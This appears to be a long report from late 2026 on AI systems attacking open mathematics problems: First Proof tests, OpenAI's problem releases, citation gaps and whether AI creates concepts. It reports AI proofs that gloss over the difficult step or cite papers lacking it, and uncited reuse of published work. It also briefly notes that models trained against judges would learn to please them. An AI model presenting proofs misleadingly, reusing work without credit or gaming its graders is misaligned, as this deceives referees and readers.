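The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of the 9/4 theorem are famous because they succeeded, but a success rate must also count failed attempts, which companies rarely publish. Terence Tao complained about this in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom list his other objections in *FrontierMath Erdős*: it is often unclear what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians helped, and how much of a solution was already in the literature. They add that researchers do not systematically compare different models on the same problems.

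### First Proof: problems with unpublished solutions

A group of mathematicians started First Proof to test AI systems on problems whose solutions no model could have seen. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research for a pilot round in February 2026. They had a proof of at most five pages for each question, and they kept the proofs encrypted for a week while anyone could try to find their own.

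*First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) reports that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten First Proof problems. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organisers, put the number between six and eight (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). The count is uncertain because nobody graded the answers formally and some were nearly impossible to check. The organisers also couldn't tell how much people had guided the systems. Companies took part with models that the public could not use. OpenAI, for example, ran an internal model on all ten problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

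In the June round, the organisers ran every system themselves, under rules described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Mathematicians contributed problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The contributors first gave each problem to several public models for up to 30 minutes, under terms that kept the companies from storing the data. Two problems dropped out because their answers followed quickly from published results. These models solved none of the final ten problems.

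Each system had one attempt at each problem, 24 hours for the whole set, and no human help. Only publicly available models could take part. The entrants were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call models many times and make them check and correct the results. One harness, ProofCouncil, came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two came from UCLA and Princeton.

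Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade the answers, which were labeled with animal names to hide which system had written them. At least two referees read each answer and rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that another specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. The top two grades counted as a pass. Bad citations alone could not lower a correct proof's grade below minor revisions.

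Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, and the best answers to two others needed major revisions. ProofCouncil did best, with six or seven correct answers depending on how one counts borderline cases, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five with a single prompt and cost $117, compared with $3,186 for ProofCouncil and $4,799 for the UCLA harness.

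### What the June answers looked like

The systems did best on problems that resembled published ones. One was about how short a Möbius band, a strip joined into a loop with a half twist, can be. In 2025 Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof that a paper band of width 1 must be longer than √3, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles whose edges may stretch or shrink, so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. Three of the four systems solved the problem by translating his proof into the new setting. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't know it might need years.

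On another problem, ProofCouncil came close to the key idea but did not identify it. Suppose coins have weights that add up to 1, and each lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p. The value p = 0.4 fails for three equal weights, because at least two coins must land heads, and the probability of that is only 0.352. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov proved that every p up to $10^{-46}$ works by connecting the problem to a conjecture of Manickam, Miklós and Singhi about sums of numbers, for which partial results existed.

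ProofCouncil instead proved the inequality for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family appears to be new. After a trivial change of scale, ProofCouncil's main tool was a case of the same conjecture, but the system did not identify it as one and so missed the result that would have covered all small p. The referees still passed the answer because its mathematics was correct and original.

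The referees were most impressed by one system's proof about a randomly fluctuating string that gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. The system proved that the string's long-run behaviour can't depend on how it starts. The contributors had needed four to five weeks and a group with the right mix of expertise to prove this, and the system used a different method.

No system made substantial progress on Larry Guth's problem about mapping one four-dimensional box onto another with a limit on how much the map may stretch areas. Running ProofCouncil on this problem cost $951. Guth had solved it as a postdoctoral researcher in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it. His main new idea was a way to distinguish the problem from a simpler one that looks much the same.

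The time a human needed to solve a problem is therefore a poor guide to whether the systems will miss it. 王方 (2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, reports two explanations for the failures. Johannes Schmitt, who helped build ProofCouncil, found that on some problems the models missed a clever step in the human proof, and that on others they took the right approach but couldn't complete the details. Williams suspects that the unsolved problems were further from the published literature rather than harder, which fits the problems about the Möbius band and Guth's boxes.

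When an answer was wrong, the flaw was often hard to see. The systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail but say little about the difficult one, sometimes calling it a standard argument or citing a paper that did not contain it. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the organisers of the February round, told Johnson that AI "doesn't write in an honest way".

### October's round and its costs

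The problems in the October round had human proofs of up to 12 pages, and wrong answers now lost points, so a system could score higher by leaving a question blank. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, ignoring faults in citation and style.

| Round | Longest human proof | Solved by at least one system | ProofCouncil | OpenAI's public model alone |
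|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | 6 to 8, not formally graded | did not enter | no controlled test |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 7 | 7, for $3,186 | 5, for $117 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 10 | 9, for $1,888 | 7, for $36 |

OpenAI's public model in October was GPT-6 Astra, which ProofCouncil also used, along with several other models. One system ran on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The run cost about $2,000, but every answer contained major errors. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists two more entrants, Anthropic's own harness and one from an academic team.

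A rise from seven to nine on two different sets of ten problems is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The fall in price is clearer. In October, the model alone solved as many problems for $36 as ProofCouncil had in June for $3,186.

These scores don't apply to research problems in general. The June selection kept only problems that weaker models had failed to solve in half an hour, so the systems would probably do better on ordinary lemmas. But each problem also had a known short proof, and an open problem may not have a short proof at all. The rules also excluded the companies' strongest models, because those were not public.

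### OpenAI's release of 6 October

The day after First Proof finished its October tests, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues examined the release in its first days. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and the model settled special cases of another 27%. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000 problems, far below the 45% success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

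Of the 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or refute a general statement by argument. About 42% come with a complete Lean proof, though when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. They estimate that a typical result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

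Some of the results depend on others in the release. One theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, which answers a version of the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. Mathematicians had known the corresponding fact about whole-number solutions since 1970. The obvious way to extend it was to define the whole numbers inside the fractions by a particular kind of formula, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need such a formula, but it relies on two other new manuscripts in the release, so anyone checking the theorem by hand has to check those too.

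The breadth of the successes shocked specialists. Xiaolei Wu writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in his field. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the "top 500" open problems among the apparent proofs. That ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which used language models to judge the relative importance of problems in pairs. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not a consensus of experts. OpenAI has not published its list of 4,000 problems, so nobody can check whether it included all 500. If it did, the model did about twice as well on them as on the whole list, perhaps because important problems usually have a large literature to draw on.

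Roman Sauer has a trick whose usefulness has surprised him several times. He replaces a manifold, a space that looks flat near each of its points, with a many-sheeted object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long times. He recently used the trick in a paper with Sabine Braun, which Hannah Alpert extended. He then found the trick and both papers in the OpenAI model's solutions to problems 207 and 335, which he described as "problems so different, they could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. By the definitions used here, his account suggests that the solutions extend known methods, but in ways the inventor of the method had not thought of.

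### The 100 most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts how many of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often were resolved in each period. The list is fixed, and no company drew it up. People and AI systems resolved 32 of the problems in the six months before December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no year had more than four.

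Many of the Erdős results settled questions that hardly anyone had worked on. The count corrects for this, because papers keep mentioning a problem only if mathematicians care about it. It is not a success rate, because it doesn't include how many attempts AI systems made or what they cost. One theorem can also settle more than one famous question. The proof about Dirichlet L-functions, for example, covered both the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation, and again ruled out Siegel zeros. If the list has separate entries for such related questions, the count rises faster than the number of discoveries.

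The count is also relevant to the view that AI mainly finds counterexamples, like the one to the unit distance conjecture. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge presented another prominent example, an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, a map given by polynomials can always be undone by polynomials if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small volumes, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

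Among the top 300 problems, however, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's 21% in October is almost the same. The gap between the AI and human shares is too small to show that AI systems avoid counterexamples, but it doesn't support the idea that they depend on them.

The change came suddenly. In mid-August, three weeks before the Navier–Stokes problem was resolved, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for AI-assisted solutions to problems on five well-known lists and found three: the Jacobian conjecture and two entries on a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Liam Price had settled one of Green's problems with GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI's Astra had settled half of the other by constructing a group that is not sofic, which means that permutations of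 finite sets can't approximate it. Mathematicians had resolved 13 problems on Green's list from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year, so the new solutions were only weak evidence of acceleration.

### Fixed lists and fixed budgets

Epoch AI maintains two collections of open problems under the name FrontierMath. One has 50 problems from different fields, including whether 47 multiplications are enough to multiply two 4×4 matrices. When Understanding AI discussed OpenAI's August results, AI systems had solved three of the 50, all among the less interesting ones. This was before the October release.

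The other, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom picked them from the 652 open entries on his site for their interest and difficulty. A system has to prove or refute each conjecture in Lean, without human guidance and with a budget of $300. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none.

This is close to the rate that Tsoukalas and colleagues reported in May, when their agent settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems, but Bloom's 68 are a harder set. The list also gets harder with every success, because problems that an inexpensive run can solve are removed. The score on the remaining problems can therefore stay low while the models improve quickly.

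The 3% score is compatible with the same public model's 70% on First Proof. A First Proof problem has a known proof of at most 12 pages, and a system may write its answer in ordinary prose. No person or earlier model had solved the FrontierMath Erdős problems, which may have no short solutions. A test with a budget of $300 per problem also cannot show what a run costing millions of dollars, like the one on Navier–Stokes, would achieve on Bloom's list.

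### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

AI systems have also entered an old race for records about elliptic curves, in which a computer can check any candidate quickly. The curve

$$y^2 = x^3 - 2$$

passes through the point (3, 5). The tangent there meets the curve at one further point, and reflecting that point in the horizontal axis gives (129/100, −383/1000). Both coordinates are again fractions. Lines through pairs of such points lead to more of them in the same way, and on this curve every point with fractional coordinates comes from (3, 5). The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points that one needs to produce infinitely many others in this way, so here it is 1.

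Most curves seem to have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare. Noam Elkies found a curve with rank at least 28 in 2006. The record stood until 2024, when he and Zev Klagsbrun found one with rank at least 29. Searchers usually begin with a family of curves designed to have many independent points. They count each curve's points modulo small primes, because a curve of high rank tends to have more than average. They then look for extra points on the few curves with unusually high counts.

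Checking a claimed record is much easier than finding it. It only requires confirming that the points lie on the curve and that a certain determinant is not zero, which proves that the points are independent. The search for records suits AI systems for the same reason program search does, because wrong suggestions can be rejected quickly. Claude needed only days to beat the human record.

Such a record does not settle whether ranks can be arbitrarily large. Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood have a heuristic argument that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, which would mean that ranks are bounded. A search can find more of these curves, but only a proof can show whether there are finitely many.

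### Which areas lag

In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* found no clear speed-up in seven long series of optimisation records, although a computer can score the results and AI might be expected to do well. One series tracks the chess program Stockfish, whose strength has grown by about 50 points a year on the standard rating scale. A language model was credited with only one change to Stockfish's main version, which made the program 0.6% faster but did not set a rating record. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI systems had made five of the improvements, but these account for a fairly small share of the total gain.

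One explanation is that companies keep such discoveries to themselves, since faster training is worth money to them. Another is that people have spent much more searching for other things, such as security flaws. Years of expert tuning may also have left little to find in these contests, whereas few people had tried to improve many of the constructions on which AlphaEvolve set records.

The seventh series was the best upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010, with no contribution from AI. Within seven weeks, OpenAI's model had lowered it to 9/4. A record can therefore stay flat because no one has found a good idea, even when there is room to improve.

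Progress in computational geometry also looked slow in August. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in the field, had 17 solutions. None were credited to AI, and 13 of them dated from 2010 or earlier. In topology and group theory, Wu noticed that the October release left the Whitehead conjecture open, although it settled several questions of similar standing. The mass gap was still open at the end of November.

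These lists are weak evidence that a whole area is beyond AI, because the tests have only one or two problems per field and can't separate a difficult field from a difficult problem. In June, metric geometry seemed the hardest field for the systems because none of them could solve Guth's problem. By October, at least one system could solve every First Proof problem, in fields from geometry and topology to statistics.

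AI systems' ability to ask good questions is harder to measure than their ability to prove results. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, so First Proof tests only proofs. Nikhil Srivastava, another organiser, told Moskowitz that a colleague had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, and one was really good.

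### Companies choose the problems

The companies decide which problems their models attempt, and which attempts the public hears about. On 1 August, OpenAI announced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all from an internal version of Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 at the public price of another OpenAI model.

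That figure covers only the successes. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried and failed to solve other problems, including the Millennium problems. Understanding AI guesses that the model solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If so, it tried at least 200 conjectures to get the ten results. The guess isn't based on data, though the October figure of 9% suggests that it was not wildly wrong.

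In October OpenAI published the total number of problems, about 4,000, which it had not done in August. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who reacted to that release, did not think this was enough. He complained that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed, and called this information necessary for any serious scientific discussion. The total partly addresses his complaint, but without the list of problems nobody can tell whether the failures cluster in particular fields, or whether OpenAI dropped unpromising problems before it started counting. The average of three hours per result is also hard to interpret, because it leaves out the time the model spent on the other 3,600 or so problems.

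Some AI companies publish their systems' failures. Google DeepMind's papers on AlphaEvolve and on the Erdős problems describe cases where the systems fell short, and Anthropic published a long record of Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Unreported failures also matter less when outsiders draw up the list of problems. A company could not have chosen First Proof's problems or the top 100 in djbinder's count, and AI systems did well on both.

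*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that companies often say their users gave the model no expert guidance, even though experts may have chosen a suitable problem, shaped the training, or picked the right answer afterwards. In Anthropic's August attempt, a software engineer, not a mathematician, prompted Claude, so expert hints are less of a concern there. But the record doesn't show how much expertise went into training the model.

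### Proofs that reuse uncited work

The ten August results also drew criticism for their citations. One of them improves a bound that Grigory Kabatiansky and Vladimir Levenshtein proved in 1978, on how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. The proof builds on a method that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Suppose that a function f on n-dimensional space satisfies f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at least a distance r from the origin, and that its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which splits f into waves, is never negative and is positive at the origin. Then the balls fill at most a fraction

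$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)}\cdot \operatorname{vol}(B_{r/2})$$

of the space, where $B_{r/2}$ is a ball of radius r/2. Every such function gives a valid bound, so the task is to find a good one.

In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) was deeply impressed by the result, but he noticed that OpenAI's account of the discovery presented the use of the Mellin transform as the first new step. The Mellin transform rewrites a function of distance as a mixture of powers of that distance, and the Fourier transform acts on each power in a simple way. A 2016 paper that OpenAI did not cite had already applied the Mellin transform to Cohn and Elkies's functions, and it was the first hit in a web search for the relevant terms. Miller, who stopped looking after the second page, also thought the document should have credited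 Cohn's work earlier, so that readers could see which ideas were new.

Miller suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or the model has absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can't trace where its ideas come from. OpenAI had not replied to him by 16 August. Its announcement had referred to the Leiden Declaration, a manifesto by mathematicians on the ethical and transparent use of AI, and he thought the manuscripts did not meet its standards.

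The missing citation does not make the bound in the August result wrong, and Miller does not suggest that the 2016 paper contained the bound. Mathematicians often combine known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions range from copies of a published argument to new combinations of known results, and that the new combinations can be legitimate research. But the omission affects how much of the result seems new, because a reader who trusted OpenAI's account would have counted the Mellin transform as an original idea.

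Missing citations also turned up in First Proof, not just in companies' reports of their own successes. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the June round asked for careful citations, and the academic teams' harnesses tried to check theirs. Yet ProofCouncil's proof about Möbius bands followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused his terms and labels for points without citing him. The UCLA harness also reused his argument, and its bibliography listed older work on the same question but not his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that reviewers would have flagged such a submission from a human as plagiarism.

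The models seem to be getting better at citing the literature. In October, the referees scored attribution separately from correctness for the first time, and First Proof found that the best systems' citations were substantially better than before. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, and in seven of the answers from ProofCouncil, whose main model was also Astra.

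## Whether AI systems have produced new concepts

We can't tell from the number of solved problems whether AI has contributed new concepts, because a system could prove hundreds of theorems without introducing a concept that mathematicians want to keep. Some sceptics think language models can't introduce such a concept at all.

1. Language models learn from text that people have already written.
2. Whatever learns from existing text can only recombine what is in it.
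3. A conceptual breakthrough is more than a recombination.
4. So language models can't make conceptual breakthroughs.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Learning from results as well as from text

Language models first learn from human writing, but their developers then train them on graded attempts at problems, a stage called reinforcement learning. The grades carry information that may not be in any text, such as which trick works on which kind of problem. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go through reinforcement learning alone, by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

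Language models are a less pure case, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a proof takes five unusual moves and the model makes each of them once in 100 attempts. It will find the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts, which is too rarely to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of each move to one in three, the model will find the proof about once in 243 attempts. Training on results can therefore let a model find a proof that it would almost never have written after training on text alone.

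Agents also gain information as they work that was not in their training text. The group of agents that settled the Navier–Stokes problem had in its prompts an unpublished solution for the Euler equations, which other copies had found days earlier. Noam Brown of OpenAI says people wrongly assume that models trained on human data cannot surpass humans, as 闻乐 (2026) reports in *AI首次自己造出数学新理论！OpenAI给张量「定价」，挑战六大课题*. Models do start from human text, but that is little evidence of how far they can go.

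### What "only recombine" rules out

In the widest sense, every proof is a recombination, but sceptics who say AI systems can "only recombine" mean something narrower. Jared Duker Lichtman pictures known mathematics as a set of points, and recombination as finding new points within their convex hull, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A creative system would find points outside that region.

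The convex hull picture makes recombination look more limiting than it is. Every point in a hull is a weighted average of the given points, so any average of 2 and 3 lies between them. But mathematicians usually combine ideas by applying one to the result of another, which is more like multiplication, where 2 and 3 give 6, 3 and 6 give 18, and 6 and 18 give 108. Even a literal hull is easy to leave in many dimensions. Among a trillion random points from a 100-dimensional ball, almost certainly none lies inside the hull of the others.

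There is better evidence that current models combine ideas in a limited way. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) quotes a comparison with human papers in which "LLM ideas are disproportionately concentrated around bridge-like opportunities and synthesis methods". The models mostly proposed connecting or merging existing lines of work, and their ideas covered a narrower range than those in the human papers.

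In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) noticed that finished results were also often alike. Three groups proved a conjecture of Uriel Feige in probability almost simultaneously, with very similar proofs, and two of them disclosed that AI had found theirs. An internal OpenAI model reproduced Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. People chose most of these problems, which explains some of the overlap. Both observations describe how particular models behave and don't establish a limit on what a model can do by learning from text.

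### Human ideas have sources too

Historical examples cast doubt on the premise that breakthroughs are more than recombinations. Even Cohen's forcing drew on earlier constructions. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, gives a more recent example from his own work. He ranks a theorem from an unpublished paper on "Garside categories" as his second best. Its proof takes a few pages, and he says the preliminaries only require copying about a dozen classical papers and replacing their axioms with slightly more general ones.

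Bessis found it hard to sense that such a theorem should exist and to find definitions that made it easy to state. Others included those definitions in a 700-page book, and one was the key ingredient when he later solved a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. A reader who compared his earlier paper with its sources line by line would have found mostly recombination and overlooked the importance of the definitions.

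In an interview with Epoch AI in early 2026, Daniel Litt described a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, since developing a new technique is arguably "taking 100 different things and putting them together in some way". He thought time was one ingredient in new ideas, because his own usually came after months with a problem, but he didn't know whether it was the only one. He said mathematicians also develop philosophies and analogies, which he had not seen in models, but he wondered whether these were just a compressed form of everything one has read.

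The sceptical argument uses "recombine" in two senses. If it means any assembly of existing parts, then forcing and Bessis's definitions are recombinations, and a recombination can be a breakthrough. If it means something narrower, such as using listed techniques in a new order, someone still has to show that models can't do more than that, and the fact that they learned from text doesn't show it. The argument therefore doesn't prove that AI systems can't make conceptual breakthroughs, which leaves open whether any has made one.

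### A narrower claim, and a test for it

*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an August essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, sorts AI results so far into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, with the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures as examples. According to the essay, nobody had yet seen an AI develop "a substantial new conceptual framework in order to solve a mathematical problem", which would involve identifying the objects central to a question and building a theory about them. The essay predicts that AI will get there, probably "sooner rather than later".

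Collas made a similar point in the same month. He wrote that AI systems did not yet choose which definitions were worth making or which objects deserved names, though he knew of nothing that would prevent it.

Most of the proofs from that autumn don't meet the essay's standard. The short proof about Siegel zeros needed no new concept, and nobody yet knows whether the chain of theta lifts in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a precedent. The best candidate for a new concept is the theory behind the lower bound for matrix multiplication. OpenAI released the theory on 24 November in an 86-page paper, *Euclidean geometry in the asymptotic spectrum of tensors*, with the company as its only named author.

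The matrix bound rests on a list of quantities that no conversion of one tensor into another can raise, and OpenAI's model took these quantities from distances between points. 闻乐 explains how the theory extends this to any number of points that share one bit of information. The quantity for the shared bit comes from the mean width of the points' convex hull, which is the distance between the outermost two points after projection onto a line, averaged over all directions. In flat space, the quantity for a bit shared by three points is half the perimeter of their triangle. This is because, once the points are projected onto a line, the longest distance is the sum of the other two, so it is half the sum of all three. Averaging over directions shrinks every distance by the same factor, which the paper's scaling undoes, leaving half the perimeter. For a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the quantity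 is 6 if the corners share one bit, and the total is 12 if each side has its own.

The companion paper on matrix multiplication replaced flat space with the tripod. People use a framework in the same way, keeping the kind of object and varying it to suit the problem. Five other companion papers appeared on the same day, covering Valiant's complexity classes (an algebraic counterpart of P and NP), circuits for Hamiltonian cycles and the permanent, the finite Fourier transform, whole-number multiplication, and the sunflower problem about families of sets.

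Lichtman thinks this may be the first time that an AI has built theory outside the hull of existing mathematics. On a plain reading, it also meets the August essay's standard, because the paper defines an object, develops a theory of it and comes with solutions to problems that people had been stuck on for decades. Zhou has since used the geometry in work on families of tensors.

One reason for caution is that the model worked inside a framework that people had built, as Wiles did with Galois representations. Strassen had already said what conditions a price must satisfy, and Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam had constructed a family of prices from entropy in 2017. It is also unclear who or what decided to look for a general theory, because OpenAI has released the finished papers but little about the order in which the ideas came. If the model proved the matrix bound first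 and developed the geometry into a theory afterwards, it still built a theory, and many human theories arose that way. If OpenAI staff asked for a geometric pricing of tensors, part of the idea is theirs.

By this report's definitions, the geometry is a conceptual breakthrough, because the lower bound depends on an object absent from the earlier literature. It is the clearest example so far for which nobody has described a human contribution to the idea. A precedent in some neglected paper could still change this classification.

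### Conjectures and definitions that began with a machine

Machine learning had led people to new definitions before language models could prove much. In 2021 researchers from DeepMind and the University of Oxford trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number defined algebraically, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The network did far better than chance, and an analysis of its predictions singled out three of the measurements. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured that it is roughly twice the signature. After finding counterexamples to their first version, they corrected the conjecture and proved it.

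A year later, Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov were trying to understand why simple machine-learning programs could recognise the rank of an elliptic curve from its point counts modulo primes. When they averaged the counts over many curves of the same rank and plotted the averages against the primes, they saw waves that number theorists had not noticed. They called the pattern murmurations, after flocks of starlings. Nina Zubrilina then proved a formula for a related pattern in modular forms. In both cases the machine had detected a regularity, and people worked out what it was and defined it.

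Language models can state conjectures themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) concerns a type of interaction between gluons, the carriers of the strong force, that many physicists expected not to occur. Physicists had found that it can occur under special conditions, and had worked out complicated expressions by hand for up to six gluons. GPT-5.2 simplified these expressions, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model proved the formula, and the physicists verified it. GPT-5.2 was extending a calculation that people had begun, using a question and data they supplied, but no person had made the conjecture before.

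Mathematicians have adopted techniques from AI systems more readily than definitions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) notes that the unit distance proof had inspired further work by August, including the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Mathematicians have also reused the random division from Erdős problem 1196 and the polynomial steps for matrix multiplication. In most of these cases, people named the technique and showed how it could be used.

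Experiments that ask models to pose questions are rarer and cruder than tests of proof. The comparison that Collas cites measured what kinds of ideas models propose, not how good the ideas were. The colleague of Nikhil Srivastava who had AI generate 100 questions found one that was really good, but there was no control. A mathematician might also discard 99 questions before settling on one, but nobody records how many they discard.

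### Why a computer can check a proof but not a concept

Lean can check a proof because the theorem states exactly what the proof must establish, but there is no similar standard for checking whether a definition is useful. For example, suppose a whole number is called blue if it has exactly two prime factors and leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. Lean accepts this definition as readily as that of a group, and one could prove correct theorems about blue numbers for years without breaking any rule of logic, even if they were pointless.

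According to Collas, the reason is that a good notion is one people can later build on, which nobody can know yet when the notion has to be ranked. A model trained on past judgements of what was good learns a substitute for quality that reflects existing taste. This matters for training because reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. A proof can be graded within minutes by a check that is hard to cheat, but the grade for a concept may take decades and depends on what other people do in the meantime.

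Developers could try several substitutes, each with a flaw.

- Other models could rank the concepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus ranks unfinished proofs in this way, partly for novelty, but Lean has the last word there. Without such a final check, a model would learn to please the judges.
- A program could measure how much a definition shortens the proofs already in Lean's library. This would reward handy abbreviations, and might have undervalued forcing, which was useful mainly for proofs that nobody had yet written.
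- Some copies of a model could work with a new definition and others without it, on problems that neither had seen. This is closest to what mathematicians mean by a fruitful idea. It is expensive, and it only detects ideas that pay off quickly.

Training may also reward good concepts indirectly. Bessis's definition showed its usefulness, in a way anyone could check, when it helped settle the K(π,1) conjecture. If a model invents a concept during a long run and the concept leads to a proof, training reinforces the behavior that produced both. This could explain how systems trained largely on problems with checkable answers came to write a theory of tensors, though that is a guess. Such training would not reward a concept that only makes a known subject clearer.

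### Understanding as the product

Some mathematicians see clarity as the purpose of mathematics. Bessis begins his essay with Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." He distinguishes official mathematics, the derivation of theorems from axioms, from a secret kind that consists of intuition and the mental work of extending it. The profession rewards the official kind. Bessis jokes that under its unwritten rules, definitions are "worth zero points" and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He says that when he proved the K(π,1) conjecture, he was living off the work of a better mathematician, his earlier self who had written the definitions.

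On his view, a concept counts only when it enlarges what people understand, which is a different test from the August essay's. The tensor geometry has barely started to meet it, because few people can have absorbed 86 dense pages and six companion papers. The proof about Siegel zeros contained no new concept but added more to people's understanding, since number theorists understood it within a month and several of them improved it.

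Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants universities to give credit for such understanding. In a guest post on Tao's blog, Sanderson (2026) defines a "motivated explanation" as work that explains how anyone would think of an idea. Unlike a proof, it can hold back a definition until the reader has seen the problem it solves, and it can begin with a mistaken idea. A motivated explanation of the 9/4 bound might start with the flat triangle, show that it gives only 2, and then introduce the tripod as a way to reduce the overhead of the shared index.

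Sanderson accepts that there will never be a proof checker like Lean for such explanations. But he thinks readers can judge whether it is clear where each new idea came from, and that their answers are close enough to yes or no to be useful. He admits that the proposal favours people like him, though he has no academic career that would benefit. Models might also learn to write these explanations, and readers' answers could serve as grades, with the usual risk that a model learns only to sound clear.

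### Standards that move after each success

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson objects to a "shell game" in which people say that of course AI can do the latest astonishing thing, that nobody ever denied it, and that the real test is whatever AI has not done yet. He admits that he did deny that AI would be able to do some of these things. He proposes judging each advance by imagining how one would have reacted to the news twenty years earlier. By that measure, a solution to a Millennium problem was the warning sign that even sceptics had agreed on.

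Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, replies in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that moving the goalposts is part of a mathematician's job. He argues that most theorems have no practical use and are important because people value them. If someone discovered how to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its value. He describes humans as "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased."

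Aaronson and Braverman can both be right, because they answer different questions. Aaronson asks what machines can do, which needs a fixed standard. Braverman asks what the profession should reward, and that may change as some kinds of work become more plentiful. It is a mistake to use Braverman's answer for Aaronson's question. Qi Guo's *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) proposes judging a paper's human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, and giving credit for choosing problems, creating concepts and organising theories. That may be a fair way to assess people, but it would be circular as a test of whether AI creates concepts, because it would subtract any concept that a standard model produced.

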